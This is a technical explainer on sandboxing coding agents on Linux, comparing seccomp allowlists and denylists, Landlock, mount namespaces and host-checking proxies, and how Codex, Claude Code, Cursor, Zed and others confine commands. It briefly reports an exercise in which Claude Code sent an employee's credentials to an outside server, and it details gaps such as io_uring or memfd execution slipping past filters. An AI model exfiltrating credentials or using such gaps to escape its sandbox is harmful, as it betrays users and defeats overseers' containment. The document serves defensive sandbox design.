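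The researchers had seen this growth while building Graphene. According to their slides for *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* (2016), Graphene could run a "hello world" program when it supported 12 system calls. About a year later, it supported 131 and could run gcc, makefiles and the Apache web server. The 131 calls are Graphene's total, so gcc may have needed fewer.

A count of system calls also misses the many different operations that a single call can perform. Linux defined 635 requests for `ioctl`, and 52 were necessary on every installation. Most of the 52 control terminals or perform general input and output. The renderer's filter allows only a few `ioctl` requests, so a shell may need looser checks even on the calls that both lists include.

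### How far the figures apply to a shell

In one respect, 224 is probably too high for a coding agent, because it covers everything on an ordinary installation, including programs an agent rarely needs, such as those that restart the machine or mount disks. The analysis also counts every call a program could make, even if the code that makes it almost never runs. This may explain why it puts the minimum for the simplest programs at 40 calls, while Graphene ran one with 12.

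The study also leaves out some of what agents use. The researchers couldn't identify the system call at 4% of the relevant places in the code. They assumed that a Python or shell script needs no system calls beyond those used by its interpreter and the main supporting libraries. They excluded libraries that a program loads while running, such as compiled extensions for scripting languages, which both npm and Python's package installer can install. The study covers only software that was already in Ubuntu's repository, so it doesn't cover programs that an agent has just compiled.

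A newer study suggests that programs can do without many of the calls they make. *Loupe* (2023) presents a tool for finding out which calls an application requires, and its authors ran the tool on more than 100 popular applications. They also compared several methods on half of the applications that run on OSv, an operating system for virtual machines:

| Method | System calls for the whole set |
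|---|---|
| Loupe | 37 |
| Estimate of how OSv's developers had chosen calls | 92 |
| Recording calls with `strace`, a tracing tool | 142 |

A trace records every call a program makes, whereas the 37 calls are the ones the applications couldn't run without. A filter copied from a trace may therefore allow many more calls than necessary. This difference is the best evidence that a shell's list could be shorter than the 2016 study implies.

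But it doesn't remove the main difficulty. OSv runs a single application in each virtual machine and doesn't support `fork`, so it can only run applications that don't need a shell's tree of processes. The researchers could also check whether a known application still worked without a given system call, which nobody can do for a test the agent hasn't written yet.

### Lists for unknown programs

Docker runs software in containers, which are groups of processes with their own namespaces and view of the filesystem. People run all kinds of Linux software in them, including compilers and test suites. Docker's developers therefore had to write the list for its default filter without knowing which programs would run under it, as would anyone writing a filter for a shell.

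Docker describes its default seccomp profile as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The profile is formally an allowlist that returns an error for any call not on it. According to Docker's documentation, it disables around 44 system calls out of more than 300, but that figure may be out of date, because the documentation's table of significant blocked calls has 55 entries. Docker blocks some of those only for certain arguments or on certain kernels.

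ATO Pathways' *The Docker Enterprise default seccomp profile must not be disabled* gives an older count of 311 allowed calls, about three times as many as a renderer may make. The document is a copy of a security rule for Docker's former commercial edition. The comparison is rough because some lists of this kind include calls that exist only on certain processors.

According to its table, Docker blocks calls that set the clock or use the kernel's key store because namespaces don't separate these between containers. It also blocks many calls that an ordinary container has no privilege to use anyway, such as those for mounting filesystems and loading kernel modules. It blocks `io_uring`, a newer interface for fast input and output, because of its history of vulnerabilities. In 2026, Docker added a check on `socket` to refuse access to the kernel's cryptographic functions, also because of a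 vulnerability.

Chromium's developers comment on the unusual calls they allow, while Docker's documentation gives a reason for each blocked call. Docker's list is formally an allowlist, but its developers build it much like a denylist, by deciding which calls are dangerous enough to block even though some programs might use them.

Unlike a denylist, an allowlist needs additions before programs can use new kernel calls. Google's *seccomp default*, a copy of the default list from the container program containerd, includes a call added in kernel version 6.13. It also allows the `inotify` calls that file watchers use, though a renderer would crash if it made them.

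Android filters the system calls made by the processes it starts for apps. Anyone can write an Android app, so Android's developers can't know in advance which calls an app will make. They start from the file used to generate the system-call functions in Android's C library, so an app can use nearly everything the library offers. According to Fuchsia's *SECCOMP BLOCKLIST APP*, a copy of one of Android's files in another Google operating system, they then subtract a blocklist and add an allowlist. The blocklist includes calls that change a process's user and group identities. Android's *SECCOMP ALLOWLIST SYSTEM*, from the release branch for Android 17, describes the same method.

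Android doesn't give a total, but its *SECCOMP ALLOWLIST COMMON* adds 44 entries to the main list, and its *SECCOMP ALLOWLIST APP* adds 23. Some calls are in both files, and many apply only to 32-bit processors. With the main list included, the total is much higher.

Comments in Android's allowlist files explain why the list grew. The common file includes `vfork` partly because a standard Java class uses it to start programs. It also includes `tkill` for `strace`, and `perf_event_open` for performance tools, though Docker blocks the latter because it could leak information about the host machine. Android's developers also allow several calls that their C library doesn't yet use, including `clone3`, which Chromium rejects. They list these calls under a heading that describes them as potentially useful.

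Most of the app entries in Android's allowlist have a bug number next to them. One is `renameat`, an older call for renaming files. Android's C library no longer uses it, but it stays on the list because some older apps still do. Tsai and colleagues found the same pattern in Ubuntu, where programs had been slow to replace `access` with the safer `faccessat`. An allowlist for unknown programs has to include new calls as software adopts them, and can rarely drop the old ones.

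### Lists for a single service

ChromeOS confines many of its background services, each with its own system-call allowlist. One list from ChromiumOS (2020), the open-source project behind ChromeOS, has only 52 calls, about half as many as the renderer's. But it includes `clone`, `execve` and `openat`, so the service can create processes, start programs and open files by name.

A list can therefore be short even if a process does its own file access, as long as the list's author knows what the process will do. The author can also add precise checks. This service may create local sockets but not internet ones, and the only signal it may send is a request to exit. It also may not make memory writable and executable at the same time. That rule would break many programs that compile code while running, but the author only had to consider one service and whatever it starts.

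A 2020 allowlist for another ChromiumOS service has 62 calls. It doesn't allow `execve`, and it permits only one `ioctl` request. A comment in the file points to ChromiumOS's instructions for generating such lists. The method depends on having a known program to run.

All four ordinary commands would fail under the 52-call list. `git commit` could open its files but couldn't rename the lock file into place. A C build couldn't delete its temporary files, and `npm install` couldn't open a socket to reach the registry. `pytest` couldn't create temporary directories for its tests, and a test of a web server couldn't listen for connections.

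## Why can a system-call filter not tell a wanted command from a harmful one?

An allowlist for a developer's shell has to include the calls that open and change files, connect to servers and start programs. Harmful commands need the same calls. In Anthropic's exercise, Claude Code sent an employee's credentials to an outside server using commands that had to open a file and connect to a host, just as `npm install` does.

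### One call, two uses

Each row below pairs an ordinary use of a system call with a harmful one:

| Call | Wanted use | Harmful use | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openat`, for reading | The compiler reads a source file | A script reads a private key | Path |
| `openat`, for writing | The agent saves a new test | A script adds a command to the user's shell start-up file | Path |
| `unlinkat` | `make clean` deletes old build output | A mistaken command deletes the user's photographs | Path |
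| `connect` | npm reaches the package registry | An install script reaches its author's server | Host |
| `execve` | The shell starts `git status` | The shell starts `git push --force`, which can overwrite colleagues' work | The program's arguments |
| `write` | Git sends a commit | Git sends a commit that contains a password | Content |

The compiler and the script both succeed if a filter allows `openat` for reading, and both fail if it refuses the call. Adding or removing other calls doesn't change this, and the same is true of every other row.

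The order of the calls doesn't help either. A seccomp filter keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't detect that a process read a key and then sent data to a server. That sequence wouldn't be strong evidence of harm anyway, because `git push` over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, often produces it. SSH reads the developer's private key to log in before git sends the commits.

### Two files

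Suppose a developer called Ana has a project in `/home/ana/shop` and an SSH key in her home directory. A program on her machine makes these two calls:

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/shop/main.c", O_RDONLY)
openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY)
```

On a 64-bit PC, the filter could receive these values:

| Field | Source file | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 257 | 257 |
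| First argument (starting directory) | -100 | -100 |
| Second argument (address of the name) | 0x7ffd5a10c2e0 | 0x7ffd5a10c2e0 |
| Third argument (flags) | 0 | 0 |

The second argument is a pointer, the address of the name in the program's memory. The two pointers are equal here because the program reuses one buffer for both names. With two buffers they would differ, but the filter still couldn't use them to identify the names, because a program can store any name at any address. The filter also receives the address of the instruction that made the call, but this can also be the same if both calls come from one function in the C library.

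A filter's result depends only on this record, so identical records must get the same result. This applies to filters that check arguments as well as to plain lists of calls.

The flags passed to `openat` specify whether a program is opening a file to read, write or create it, so a filter could allow `openat` for reading only. But git and the compiler also have to write files, and the flags don't indicate where.

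If a program opens only a few known files, its programmer can store their names in memory that nothing can change and have the filter accept only pointers to those exact addresses. This doesn't help with a shell, because each `execve` replaces the process's memory and the next program would have its own names at its own addresses.

### Two servers

A connection raises the same problem. The addresses below are ones that the internet's standards reserve for examples:

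```
connect(5, {192.0.2.10, port 443}, 16)
connect(5, {203.0.113.7, port 443}, 16)
```

When a program connects to a server, the filter receives call number 42, the socket's descriptor (5), a pointer and the length of the address structure in bytes (16). The network address and port are in the structure the pointer refers to, which the filter cannot read. It therefore has no basis for distinguishing a connection to a package registry from one to a thief's server.

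Even if a filter could read the structure passed to `connect`, it would find a numeric address rather than a host name. Many unrelated websites can share one address, and a large service can change its addresses without warning. A rule that allows only the registry therefore needs the host name.

### Why the filter does not follow pointers

It would be natural to let the filter read the name from memory. The kernel doesn't offer this, and the main reason is that the memory belongs to the process under restriction, which can change it. If a filter did follow the pointer, the following could happen:

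1. One thread calls `openat` with a pointer to the name of a source file.
2. The filter reads the name and approves it.
3. Another thread in the same process writes a different name into the buffer.
4. The kernel reads the buffer and opens the file that it now names.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the filter checks one name and the kernel uses another. Plain numbers don't have this weakness. The kernel has already taken them from the processor's registers by the time the filter runs, so another thread can't change them.

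Even if the name stayed the same, it would not identify a file. The file that `notes.txt` refers to depends on the current directory, and `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt` may be a symbolic link to another file. To find out which file a program will get, the filter would have to do the same directory search as the kernel. Another process could then replace one of those directories before the kernel searched.

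The lack of a path makes it harder to build sandboxes for agents. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland (2026) and two colleagues describe how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, keeps the agent away from files the user lists in `.cursorignore`. On macOS, the sandbox can check each file operation as it happens. On Linux, Cursor has to find the ignored files and replace them with unreadable copies, which is the slowest part of its Linux sandbox. The engineers would prefer to check on demand there too, but Linux "doesn't provide easy access to the file path" in a seccomp filter.

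### Restrictions that apply to the file itself

The filter runs at the start of a system call. If the filter allows `openat`, the kernel copies the path into its own memory and follows it one directory at a time to a file. A restriction at this later stage applies to the file the process will get, and the process can no longer change the kernel's copy of the path.

A mount namespace, which determines the filesystems a process can see, works at this stage. Bubblewrap, for instance, could start Ana's commands in a namespace that contains `/usr` and her project but not `.ssh`. The filter would allow both example calls. The first would open `main.c`, and the second would fail with "no such file or directory" because the namespace doesn't contain that path.

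Salaün says that namespaces can help build sandboxes but warns that they weren't designed for access control, so they lack fine-grained restrictions. For example, a mount can make a directory read-only, but it can't let a program create files in a directory without also letting it delete them. He adds that namespaces are complex enough to cause security problems of their own, especially when untrusted processes can manipulate them.

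### Landlock's rights

Landlock checks actions on files and directories directly. A process first chooses which kinds of action its ruleset will handle, and Landlock denies all of those by default. The process then adds rules that grant some of the actions for a directory and everything beneath it. Ana's rules might be:

```
/usr              execute, read, list
/home/ana/shop    read, list, write, truncate, create, delete
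```

When the compiler opens `main.c`, a rule on the path to the file grants read access, so the call succeeds. No rule covers any directory on the path to the private key, so the kernel returns EACCES ("permission denied").

The process identifies each directory by passing Landlock an open file descriptor, so the rule applies to the directory itself rather than to the text of its path. A symbolic link from the project to the key therefore doesn't make the key readable.

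These are the rights that a rule can grant:

| Object | Permitted actions | Landlock version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Execute, read, write | 1 |
| Files | Truncate, which cuts a file short | 3 |
| Device files | Send `ioctl` requests | 5 |
| Directories | List the contents | 1 |
| Directories | Create files, directories, symbolic links, local sockets, named pipes and two kinds of device file | 1 |
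| Directories | Delete files and empty directories | 1 |
| Directories | Move or link files between directories | 2 |
| Local sockets that have a path | Connect to a server outside the sandbox | 9 |
| TCP ports | Use a local port, connect to a remote port | 4 |
| UDP ports | Use a local port, send to a remote port | 10 |

That makes seventeen rights for the filesystem and four for the network. Since version 6, a ruleset can also stop a process from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox or connecting to them through "abstract" local sockets, which have a name but no file. Salaün notes that neither restriction allows exceptions.

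Salaün (2026) submitted the UDP rights for Linux 7.2 in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*. On older kernels, a ruleset could block all TCP connections and still leave UDP open. His *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* improves logging and fixes bugs but adds no rights, so the table also holds for Linux 7.3, released in October 2026.

A path rule has to account for files being moved. If Ana's ruleset let a program move any file into her project, the program could move the key there and then read it. Landlock prevents this by refusing a move that would give the file more access rights. It returns the error that Linux normally uses when the two directories are on different disks. Many programs respond to that error by copying the file, but the copy also fails because the program can't read the original.

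Within one ruleset, Landlock grants access to a file if any rule for that file or a directory above it allows the access, so Ana can't allow her whole home directory and then exclude `.ssh`. She has to allow only the directories her commands need, and Salaün recommends placing rights as low in the directory tree as possible. Exceptions inside a project are harder to express, which may partly explain why Cursor has to treat ignored files one by one.

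Landlock also can't yet restrict `stat`, `chmod`, `chown` and several other families of calls, so a program that can't read Ana's key can still find out how large it is. A process also keeps the access it had to files it opened before applying the ruleset.

### A proxy that reads host names

Landlock's network rules specify ports but not hosts. A rule that permits connections to port 443, the usual port for secure websites, would allow both example `connect` calls.

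A sandbox can control which hosts its process tree reaches by blocking direct connections and allowing connections only to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. To download a package, npm connects to the proxy and sends it the registry's hostname. If the name is on the proxy's list of allowed hosts, the proxy looks up the address and makes the connection.

Docs.rs' *landstrip 0.4.0* contains the source code of a sandbox for coding agents that works this way. Landstrip can run one proxy for HTTP and one for SOCKS, a more general proxy protocol, and both follow the same policy on domain names. Before it starts a command, it sets the environment variables in which many programs look for a proxy's address and removes `NO_PROXY`, which lists hosts for which a program should skip the proxy.

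Ignoring these variables doesn't let a program bypass the proxies, because Landstrip permits TCP connections only to the local ports where the proxies listen.

The proxy can read the host's name but usually can't read the data sent over the connection, because the program and the server encrypt it. It can therefore distinguish rows of the first table that differ in the host, but not rows that differ only in the content.

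### Can a supervisor read the arguments instead?

Landstrip's handling of `connect` suggests an objection to the argument so far. The supervisor process that receives a call through the "notify" action is an ordinary program, and with permission it can read another process's memory. It could therefore look up the file name or network address before deciding whether to allow the call.

The kernel pauses the thread that made the call and sends the supervisor a notification. This contains an identifier, the process's number and the same record that the filter received. The supervisor can then answer in three ways:

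- It can supply a return value, so the program continues as if the kernel had executed the call.
- It can return an error.
- It can tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

Letting a call continue brings back the gap between check and use. The supervisor reads a harmless name and approves it, but the kernel then reads the name again from the program's memory, where another thread may have changed it. The Linux man-pages therefore warn that supervisors must not use notifications to make security decisions. Notifications are meant to let a supervisor perform calls on a program's behalf. Letting a call continue is acceptable only if another mechanism, such as Landlock, would stop it if its arguments had changed.

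Salaün objects more broadly to using any ordinary process to enforce restrictions on the kernel's resources. Such a process risks races, and it must also imitate the kernel's own logic, so it will make wrong decisions wherever it imitates that logic incorrectly.

A supervisor can avoid the race if it makes the call itself, using its own copy of the arguments. According to its source code, landstrip does this for `connect`:

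1. The notification supplies the socket's descriptor, a pointer to the address and the address's length.
2. The supervisor copies the address into its own memory.
3. It obtains a duplicate of the program's socket.
4. It checks the copied address against its policy, and returns EACCES if the policy doesn't permit it.
5. It calls `connect` on the duplicate, using the copied address.
6. It sends the result back to the program.

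Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the program ends up with a working connection. The program can overwrite the original address after the second step, but nothing reads that address again, so the supervisor connects to the address it checked.

Local sockets take more work, because a program can give a path relative to its current directory. Landstrip looks up that directory, makes the path absolute and compares it with the permitted paths. This is the kind of imitation Salaün warns about, since the supervisor has to resolve the path as the kernel would.

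The same approach can work for files. The supervisor would copy the name, open the file itself, check what it had opened and pass the program a descriptor. Chromium's broker does much the same for its utility processes. But a supervisor for a shell would have to emulate `openat`, `rename`, `unlinkat` and many other calls for any program the shell runs, and each program has its own current directory and perhaps its own namespaces. A build that opens thousands of headers would also have to wait for the supervisor at each one. Landstrip instead uses Landlock for its file rules and sends only `bind` and `connect` to its supervisor for a decision.

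User notification therefore lets a sandbox decide based on the address or path, but the supervisor makes that decision. The filter only chooses which calls to forward, and it still does so by system-call number.

### What a filter can still refuse

A filter is still useful in a developer's sandbox. It can't tell a wanted `openat` from a harmful one, but it can block an entire kind of operation that ordinary development doesn't need. Compilers, git and package managers don't normally load kernel modules, mount filesystems or inspect other processes' memory, so a filter can block all of these by system-call number, without checking any path.

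The filter can also refuse some kinds of socket, because the first argument of `socket` is a plain number that specifies the address type: 1 for local sockets, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. Refusing 2 and 10 stops a process tree from creating new internet sockets. That works for a command that only formats code, but it would make `npm install` fail. Landstrip uses the same argument to refuse all local sockets when its policy permits no paths for them.

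Landstrip's network filter is a denylist with rules for only a few calls, such as `socket`, `bind` and `connect`. A denylist has to cover every way of making the same request. A program can use `io_uring` to open files and make connections without calling `openat` or `connect`, so a sandbox that relies on filtering those calls should also block `io_uring`.

Some developers will need even the rarer calls. Debuggers such as `gdb` and the tracing tool `strace` depend on `ptrace`. If a filter blocks `ptrace`, a coding agent can still compile a crashing program and run its tests, but it can't step through the program in a debugger.

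## What do coding agents restrict on Linux instead?

Coding agents use bubblewrap or Landlock to limit which files a command can reach, and a network namespace or a proxy to limit which servers it can reach. Some also install a seccomp filter, but it allows every system call it doesn't list. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the clearest example because its source code is public and its developers have explained most changes to its filter.

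### How Codex starts a command

On Linux, Codex runs each command through a helper program. The helper's README, as it stood when viyatb-oai (2026), in *fix(network-proxy): harden linux proxy bridge helpers*, changed the filter in April, and the source code together give these steps (viyatb-oai is the username of a Codex developer):

1. The helper starts bubblewrap, which creates new user and process namespaces. If the command may not use the network, bubblewrap also creates an empty network namespace.
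2. Bubblewrap mounts the whole filesystem read-only. It then mounts the directories that the agent may change as writable, and mounts protected directories inside them, such as `.git`, read-only again.
3. Bubblewrap starts the helper a second time, inside the new namespaces.
4. The second copy sets the `no_new_privs` flag and installs the seccomp filter.
5. It calls `execve` to replace itself with the command, which inherits the flag and the filter.

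The helper can't set the flag until the fourth step because bubblewrap is a setuid program on many machines. If the helper set the flag first, bubblewrap wouldn't get the rights it needs to create the namespaces.

### The calls that Codex refuses

The filter's code appears in *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*, a change to Codex from 21 February 2026. For a command without network access, it had rules for 19 calls:

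```
connections         connect  accept  accept4  bind  listen  shutdown
socket addresses    getpeername  getsockname
socket options      getsockopt  setsockopt
messages            sendto  sendmmsg  recvmmsg
other processes     ptrace
queued requests     io_uring_setup  io_uring_enter  io_uring_register
unless local        socket  socketpair
```

The filter blocks the first 17 regardless of their arguments. It blocks `socket` and `socketpair` unless the first argument specifies a local socket. It allows all other calls.

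| | Chromium's renderer | Codex, network off |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | Crash the process | Allow the call |
| What the filter names | About a hundred calls to allow, plus some to refuse gently | 19 calls to refuse |
| Starting a program | Refuses `execve` | Allows it |
| Opening a file by name | Refuses `openat` | Allows it, and the mounts determine which files exist and which are writable |
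| Internet sockets | Refuses them | Refuses them |
| Local sockets | Allows connected pairs only | Allows pairs and new sockets, but refuses `connect` and `bind` |
| What happens on refusal | An error or a crash, depending on the call | EPERM, and the program keeps running |
| A call added to a later kernel | Crash | Allowed |

Codex's filter is stricter than the renderer's in a few places. It blocks `sendto`, `getsockopt` and `setsockopt` entirely, while a renderer may use them with certain arguments because it communicates with the rest of the browser through sockets.

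Fifteen of the 19 rules in Codex's seccomp filter concern sockets. Seccomp is mainly used elsewhere to protect the kernel, but Codex mostly uses it for access control, to keep commands off the network. When Codex relied on Landlock for files, its Landlock rules didn't cover the network, so the seccomp filter was the only barrier to network access. Bubblewrap's empty network namespace now provides most of the same protection. The filter still matters for local sockets that have a path, because a network namespace doesn't isolate them.

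If a command has full network access and Codex isn't routing its traffic through a managed proxy, Codex installs no filter. The command can then use `ptrace` and `io_uring` as well, although neither has much to do with whether it may reach the internet. This also suggests that the filter isn't meant mainly to protect the kernel, since Codex would then keep it in place even for commands with full network access.

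### Two repairs in 2025

Codex's filter has never refused more than a small part of what Linux offers, but it has still broken ordinary tools.

In August 2025, a Codex developer couldn't run `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code for common mistakes, inside the sandbox. *Fix AF_UNIX, sockpair, recvfrom in linux sandbox* (Thompson, 2025) includes a trace of the failure. One process called `socketpair` to create two connected local sockets, and the sandbox's filter returned EPERM. Another process got the same error from `recvfrom` when it tried to receive eight bytes.

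Neither call involved the internet. Programs often use a pair of local sockets to exchange messages with a child process, and a filter meant to block network traffic also blocked these messages. This was partly due to a bug, because the filter was supposed to allow local sockets. Thompson fixed the bug, allowed `socketpair` for local sockets and allowed `recvfrom` without restriction. He expected the change to help other tools that start worker processes similarly.

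He considered `recvfrom` safe because a command couldn't open a new internet socket to receive from. But he noted that someone should check whether a command could inherit an already open socket, because the filter would no longer stop it from reading incoming data.

In December 2025, one of Codex's own components, `shell-tool-mcp`, couldn't run on Linux with Bash in a read-only sandbox because the filter blocked `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`. Bolin's *fix* (2025) allowed both. He believed that earlier developers had blocked them out of caution, and argued that `send` and `recv` already gave commands much the same abilities.

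That argument is slightly wrong, because on 64-bit PCs `send` is a C library function that makes the `sendto` call, which the filter still blocked in February 2026. But its conclusion holds, because a program can instead send data through a connected socket with `write`.

Bolin also gave the more general reason that the right defence was "preventing access to the potentially hazardous file descriptor in the first place", rather than treating the system call as the security boundary.

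Chromium's renderer works on the same principle and depends on `recvmsg` to receive its descriptors. Chromium can enforce the principle with its system-call filter by refusing `openat` and `socket`. But a shell has to open its own files, so Codex needs mounts or Landlock rules to determine which descriptors a command can obtain.

These two cases are modest but direct evidence against using a tight allowlist for a coding agent's shell. The filter refused only about twenty calls, nearly all from one area of the kernel, but still broke a standard Rust tool and part of Codex. The renderer's filter refuses a couple of hundred more. Both failures were also easier to fix than most would be, because the people affected worked on Codex and could trace the problem to the filter and change it.

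### Additions in 2026

The 2025 changes loosened the filter, but changes in early 2026 made it block more system calls, starting with the three `io_uring` calls. The developers listed these calls in their summary but gave no reason for blocking them.

`io_uring` lets a program put requests, such as reading a file, opening one or connecting to a server, in a queue that it shares with the kernel. The kernel processes them without a separate system call for each, which saves time in programs that handle a lot of data. But a seccomp filter checks only system calls, so it can check the call that tells the kernel to process the queue but not the requests in it. If a filter blocks `connect` but allows `io_uring`, a program can still connect to a server through the queue.

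*ai-jail 0.8.3*, the source code of another sandbox for coding agents, gives this reason for refusing the same three calls. It adds that agents don't need `io_uring` because ordinary reads and writes are sufficient. OpenAI may have restricted `io_uring` for the same reason, but Docker's reason, the interface's history of vulnerabilities, is also plausible.

The gap affects rules that depend on the filter, but Bubblewrap's mounts and Landlock's path rules still apply to a queued request because the kernel enforces them when it opens the file.

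The second addition, in April 2026, covered `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`, which read and write another process's memory. According to viyatb-oai, Codex had begun to run small helper processes that carry a command's network traffic, and a command running as the same user might have been able to inspect or change the helpers' memory. The change also marked the helpers as "non-dumpable", which makes Linux restrict other processes' access to them. The list then had 21 calls, assuming the rest of it had not changed in the meantime.

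Codex already refused `ptrace`, which can also read and change another process's memory, but these two calls stayed open until somebody thought of them.

### Proxy mode

Codex needed the helper processes for a mode in which commands can reach the internet, but only through a proxy that checks each destination. Bubblewrap gives the command a network namespace with no route to the outside, and Codex then builds a bridge out of it:

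1. The proxy listens on a local TCP port on the developer's machine.
2. A helper outside the sandbox connects that port to a local socket with a path.
3. A helper inside the sandbox listens on a TCP port in the command's own namespace, and forwards whatever it receives to the local socket.
4. Once the bridge is working, Codex installs the filter and starts the command.

A request from a program such as npm goes through the port inside the namespace to the local socket, then to the proxy. If Codex can't find a usable proxy address, it doesn't run the command.

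The filter for this mode almost reverses the usual socket rules:

| Call | Network off | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| `socket`, internet | Refused | Allowed |
| `socket`, local | Allowed | Refused |
| `socketpair`, local | Allowed | Refused |
| `connect`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept` | Refused | Allowed |
| `ptrace` and `io_uring` | Refused | Refused |

The command needs `connect` to reach the bridge. The filter can't check a connection's destination, but it doesn't need to, because the namespace contains nothing to connect to except the bridge and the command's own servers. However, a local socket with a path could let a command bypass the bridge. The filter can't read the path, so it blocks all local sockets.

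The trace from the `cargo clippy` failure in August 2025 showed a call to `socketpair` for local sockets. With this change, the filter again refuses that call with EPERM in proxy mode, so `cargo clippy` should fail in the same way unless the Rust tools have changed since. The description of the change mentions no such failure, and it isn't clear whether users have run into one. The README still described the restriction in late April 2026, after two months of use.

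Codex's developers have had to deal with local sockets on macOS too. In March 2026, *Improve macOS Seatbelt network and unix socket handling* (viyatb-oai, 2026) rewrote the rules there so that tools that use these sockets would work more reliably.

### From Landlock to bubblewrap

OpenAI has also changed how Codex restricts files. For a time, Codex mounted certain directories read-only before it applied Landlock. In January 2026, viyatb-oai's *revert* (2026) removed that step, so Landlock again handled files alone. By February, users could opt in to bubblewrap, according to the README quoted with viyatb-oai's change that month. Codex 0.115.0 then made bubblewrap the default, according to viyatb-oai's *fix(sandboxing): reject WSL1 bubblewrap sandboxing*. Users can still select Landlock as a fallback.

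The Landlock version let a command read every file on the machine but write only to `/dev/null` and a list of permitted directories. Bubblewrap allows exceptions within exceptions. In the README's example, a command may write to `/repo`, may not access `/repo/a`, and may write to `/repo/a/b`. A single Landlock ruleset can't grant access to a directory and then deny it to a subdirectory, so Codex falls back to Landlock only for policies that the older, simpler model can express.

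Users can also make files unreadable by pattern, for example every file whose name ends in `.env`. Codex searches for matching files before it starts the command and masks each one. Cursor does much the same for ignored files.

The settings that users see also cover files and network destinations rather than individual system calls. OpenAI says that, by default, a Codex command may change files in the workspace but has no network access. Users can define named profiles with file permissions, domain rules and socket rules, according to OpenAI's configuration guide. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, which has a writable directory for development work and a list of expected network destinations. Codex needs approval to reach unfamiliar ones.

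### Why these filters are denylists

ai-jail runs commands under bubblewrap and Landlock, with a seccomp filter as a third layer. According to comments in *ai-jail 0.8.3*, an allowlist was considered and rejected because agents run compilers, language runtimes and other tools "whose syscall needs are unpredictable".

The ai-jail filter does the job that Codex's mostly leaves aside. On a 64-bit PC it refuses 43 calls, none of which is an ordinary network call:

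| Purpose | Calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loading kernel modules | 3 | `init_module` |
| Controlling or replacing the running system | 4 | `reboot`, `kexec_load` |
| Mounting filesystems and managing swap space | 12 | `mount`, `fsopen` |
| Inspecting other processes | 4 | `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv` |
| Features common in kernel exploits | 3 | `bpf`, `userfaultfd` |
| Queued requests | 3 | `io_uring_setup` |
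| Leaving the sandbox's namespaces or file view | 3 | `setns`, `unshare` |
| Changing the clock | 3 | `clock_settime` |
| The kernel's key store | 3 | `keyctl` |
| Other privileged or hardware functions | 5 | `quotactl`, `iopl` |

A stricter "lockdown" mode blocks five more system calls. Three of them control where a program's memory sits on machines with several processors. The normal mode allows them because some language runtimes, including those for Java and Go, have legitimate uses for them.

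The list contains seven newer mounting calls as well as `mount` itself, because Linux gained a second way to mount filesystems.

ai-jail's author deliberately left `clone3` off the filter's list of blocked calls. The filter returns EPERM for every call it blocks, so blocking `clone3` would have broken every program that uses threads. Chromium avoids this problem by returning ENOSYS, which makes the C library fall back to `clone`. ai-jail also has little reason to block `clone3`, because a shell is allowed to start both threads and processes.

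The sandbox filter in NVIDIA's OpenShell started closer to Codex's design, restricting only socket types. In April 2026, *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (johntmyers, 2026) added restrictions on nine more calls, including `ptrace`, `mount`, `bpf` and `io_uring_setup`.

One of the nine is `memfd_create`, which creates a file that exists only in memory. A renderer may use this call freely, probably because it can't start programs, so the file is just data. A process under an agent's shell could run the file as a program, and there would be no path for file rules to check. The same change also blocks the form of `execveat` that starts a program from a descriptor. Developers can't simply copy the browser's decisions about individual calls into an agent's filter, because a call that is harmless in one sandbox can be worth blocking in another.

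### Claude Code, Cursor and Zed

Three other coding agents use much the same combination:

| Agent | Files | Network by default | System-call filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap | A proxy, with no hosts allowed in advance | Optional, for local sockets |
| Cursor | Landlock and an overlay filesystem | Needs approval | Refuses "unsafe" calls |
| Zed | Bubblewrap | None | None mentioned |

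Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can write to the current directory and its subdirectories and read nearly everything on the machine. On Linux, the sandbox needs bubblewrap and `socat`, a program that relays the command's traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname, and Claude Code asks the user about each new host.

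The sandbox works without a seccomp filter, but users who want to block local sockets can install one as part of a separate package. Blocking these sockets can also disable features that don't obviously depend on them. On Windows machines running Linux through WSL2, for example, it stops commands from starting Windows programs, because WSL2 passes those requests through a local socket.

Blocking local sockets can also break commit signing. Developers often keep their signing key in a background program such as `ssh-agent`, which git contacts through a local socket. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide that uses the same setting names as Claude Code, explains that on macOS a user can permit that one socket by its path. On Linux, signing works only with a setting that opens every local socket visible inside the sandbox, presumably because the filter can't read a socket's path.

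If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though administrators can configure it not to start. Some tools don't work in the sandbox, so Anthropic recommends running `docker` outside it and turning off `watchman`, a file watcher used by the JavaScript test runner Jest.

Cursor's developers combined Landlock and seccomp themselves because no existing project supported their list of ignored files. Landlock handles file access, and seccomp blocks calls they consider unsafe. Haugland and colleagues' description of the design doesn't name those calls, but it suggests a denylist like the others. They report that many commands need unexpected privileges "even for basic test or build steps", which makes an allowlist hard to write. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. Sandboxed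 agents asked for more access mostly to use the internet.

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, has sandboxed the agent's terminal and web-fetching tool by default since version 1.14. According to Zed, the default rules let the agent write only inside the project's directories and give it no network access. Zed's announcement describes bubblewrap's namespaces as the Linux mechanism and doesn't mention a system-call filter. If there is none, a command in the sandbox can reach most of the kernel's code, apart from what bubblewrap's settings and the user's lack of privileges rule out.

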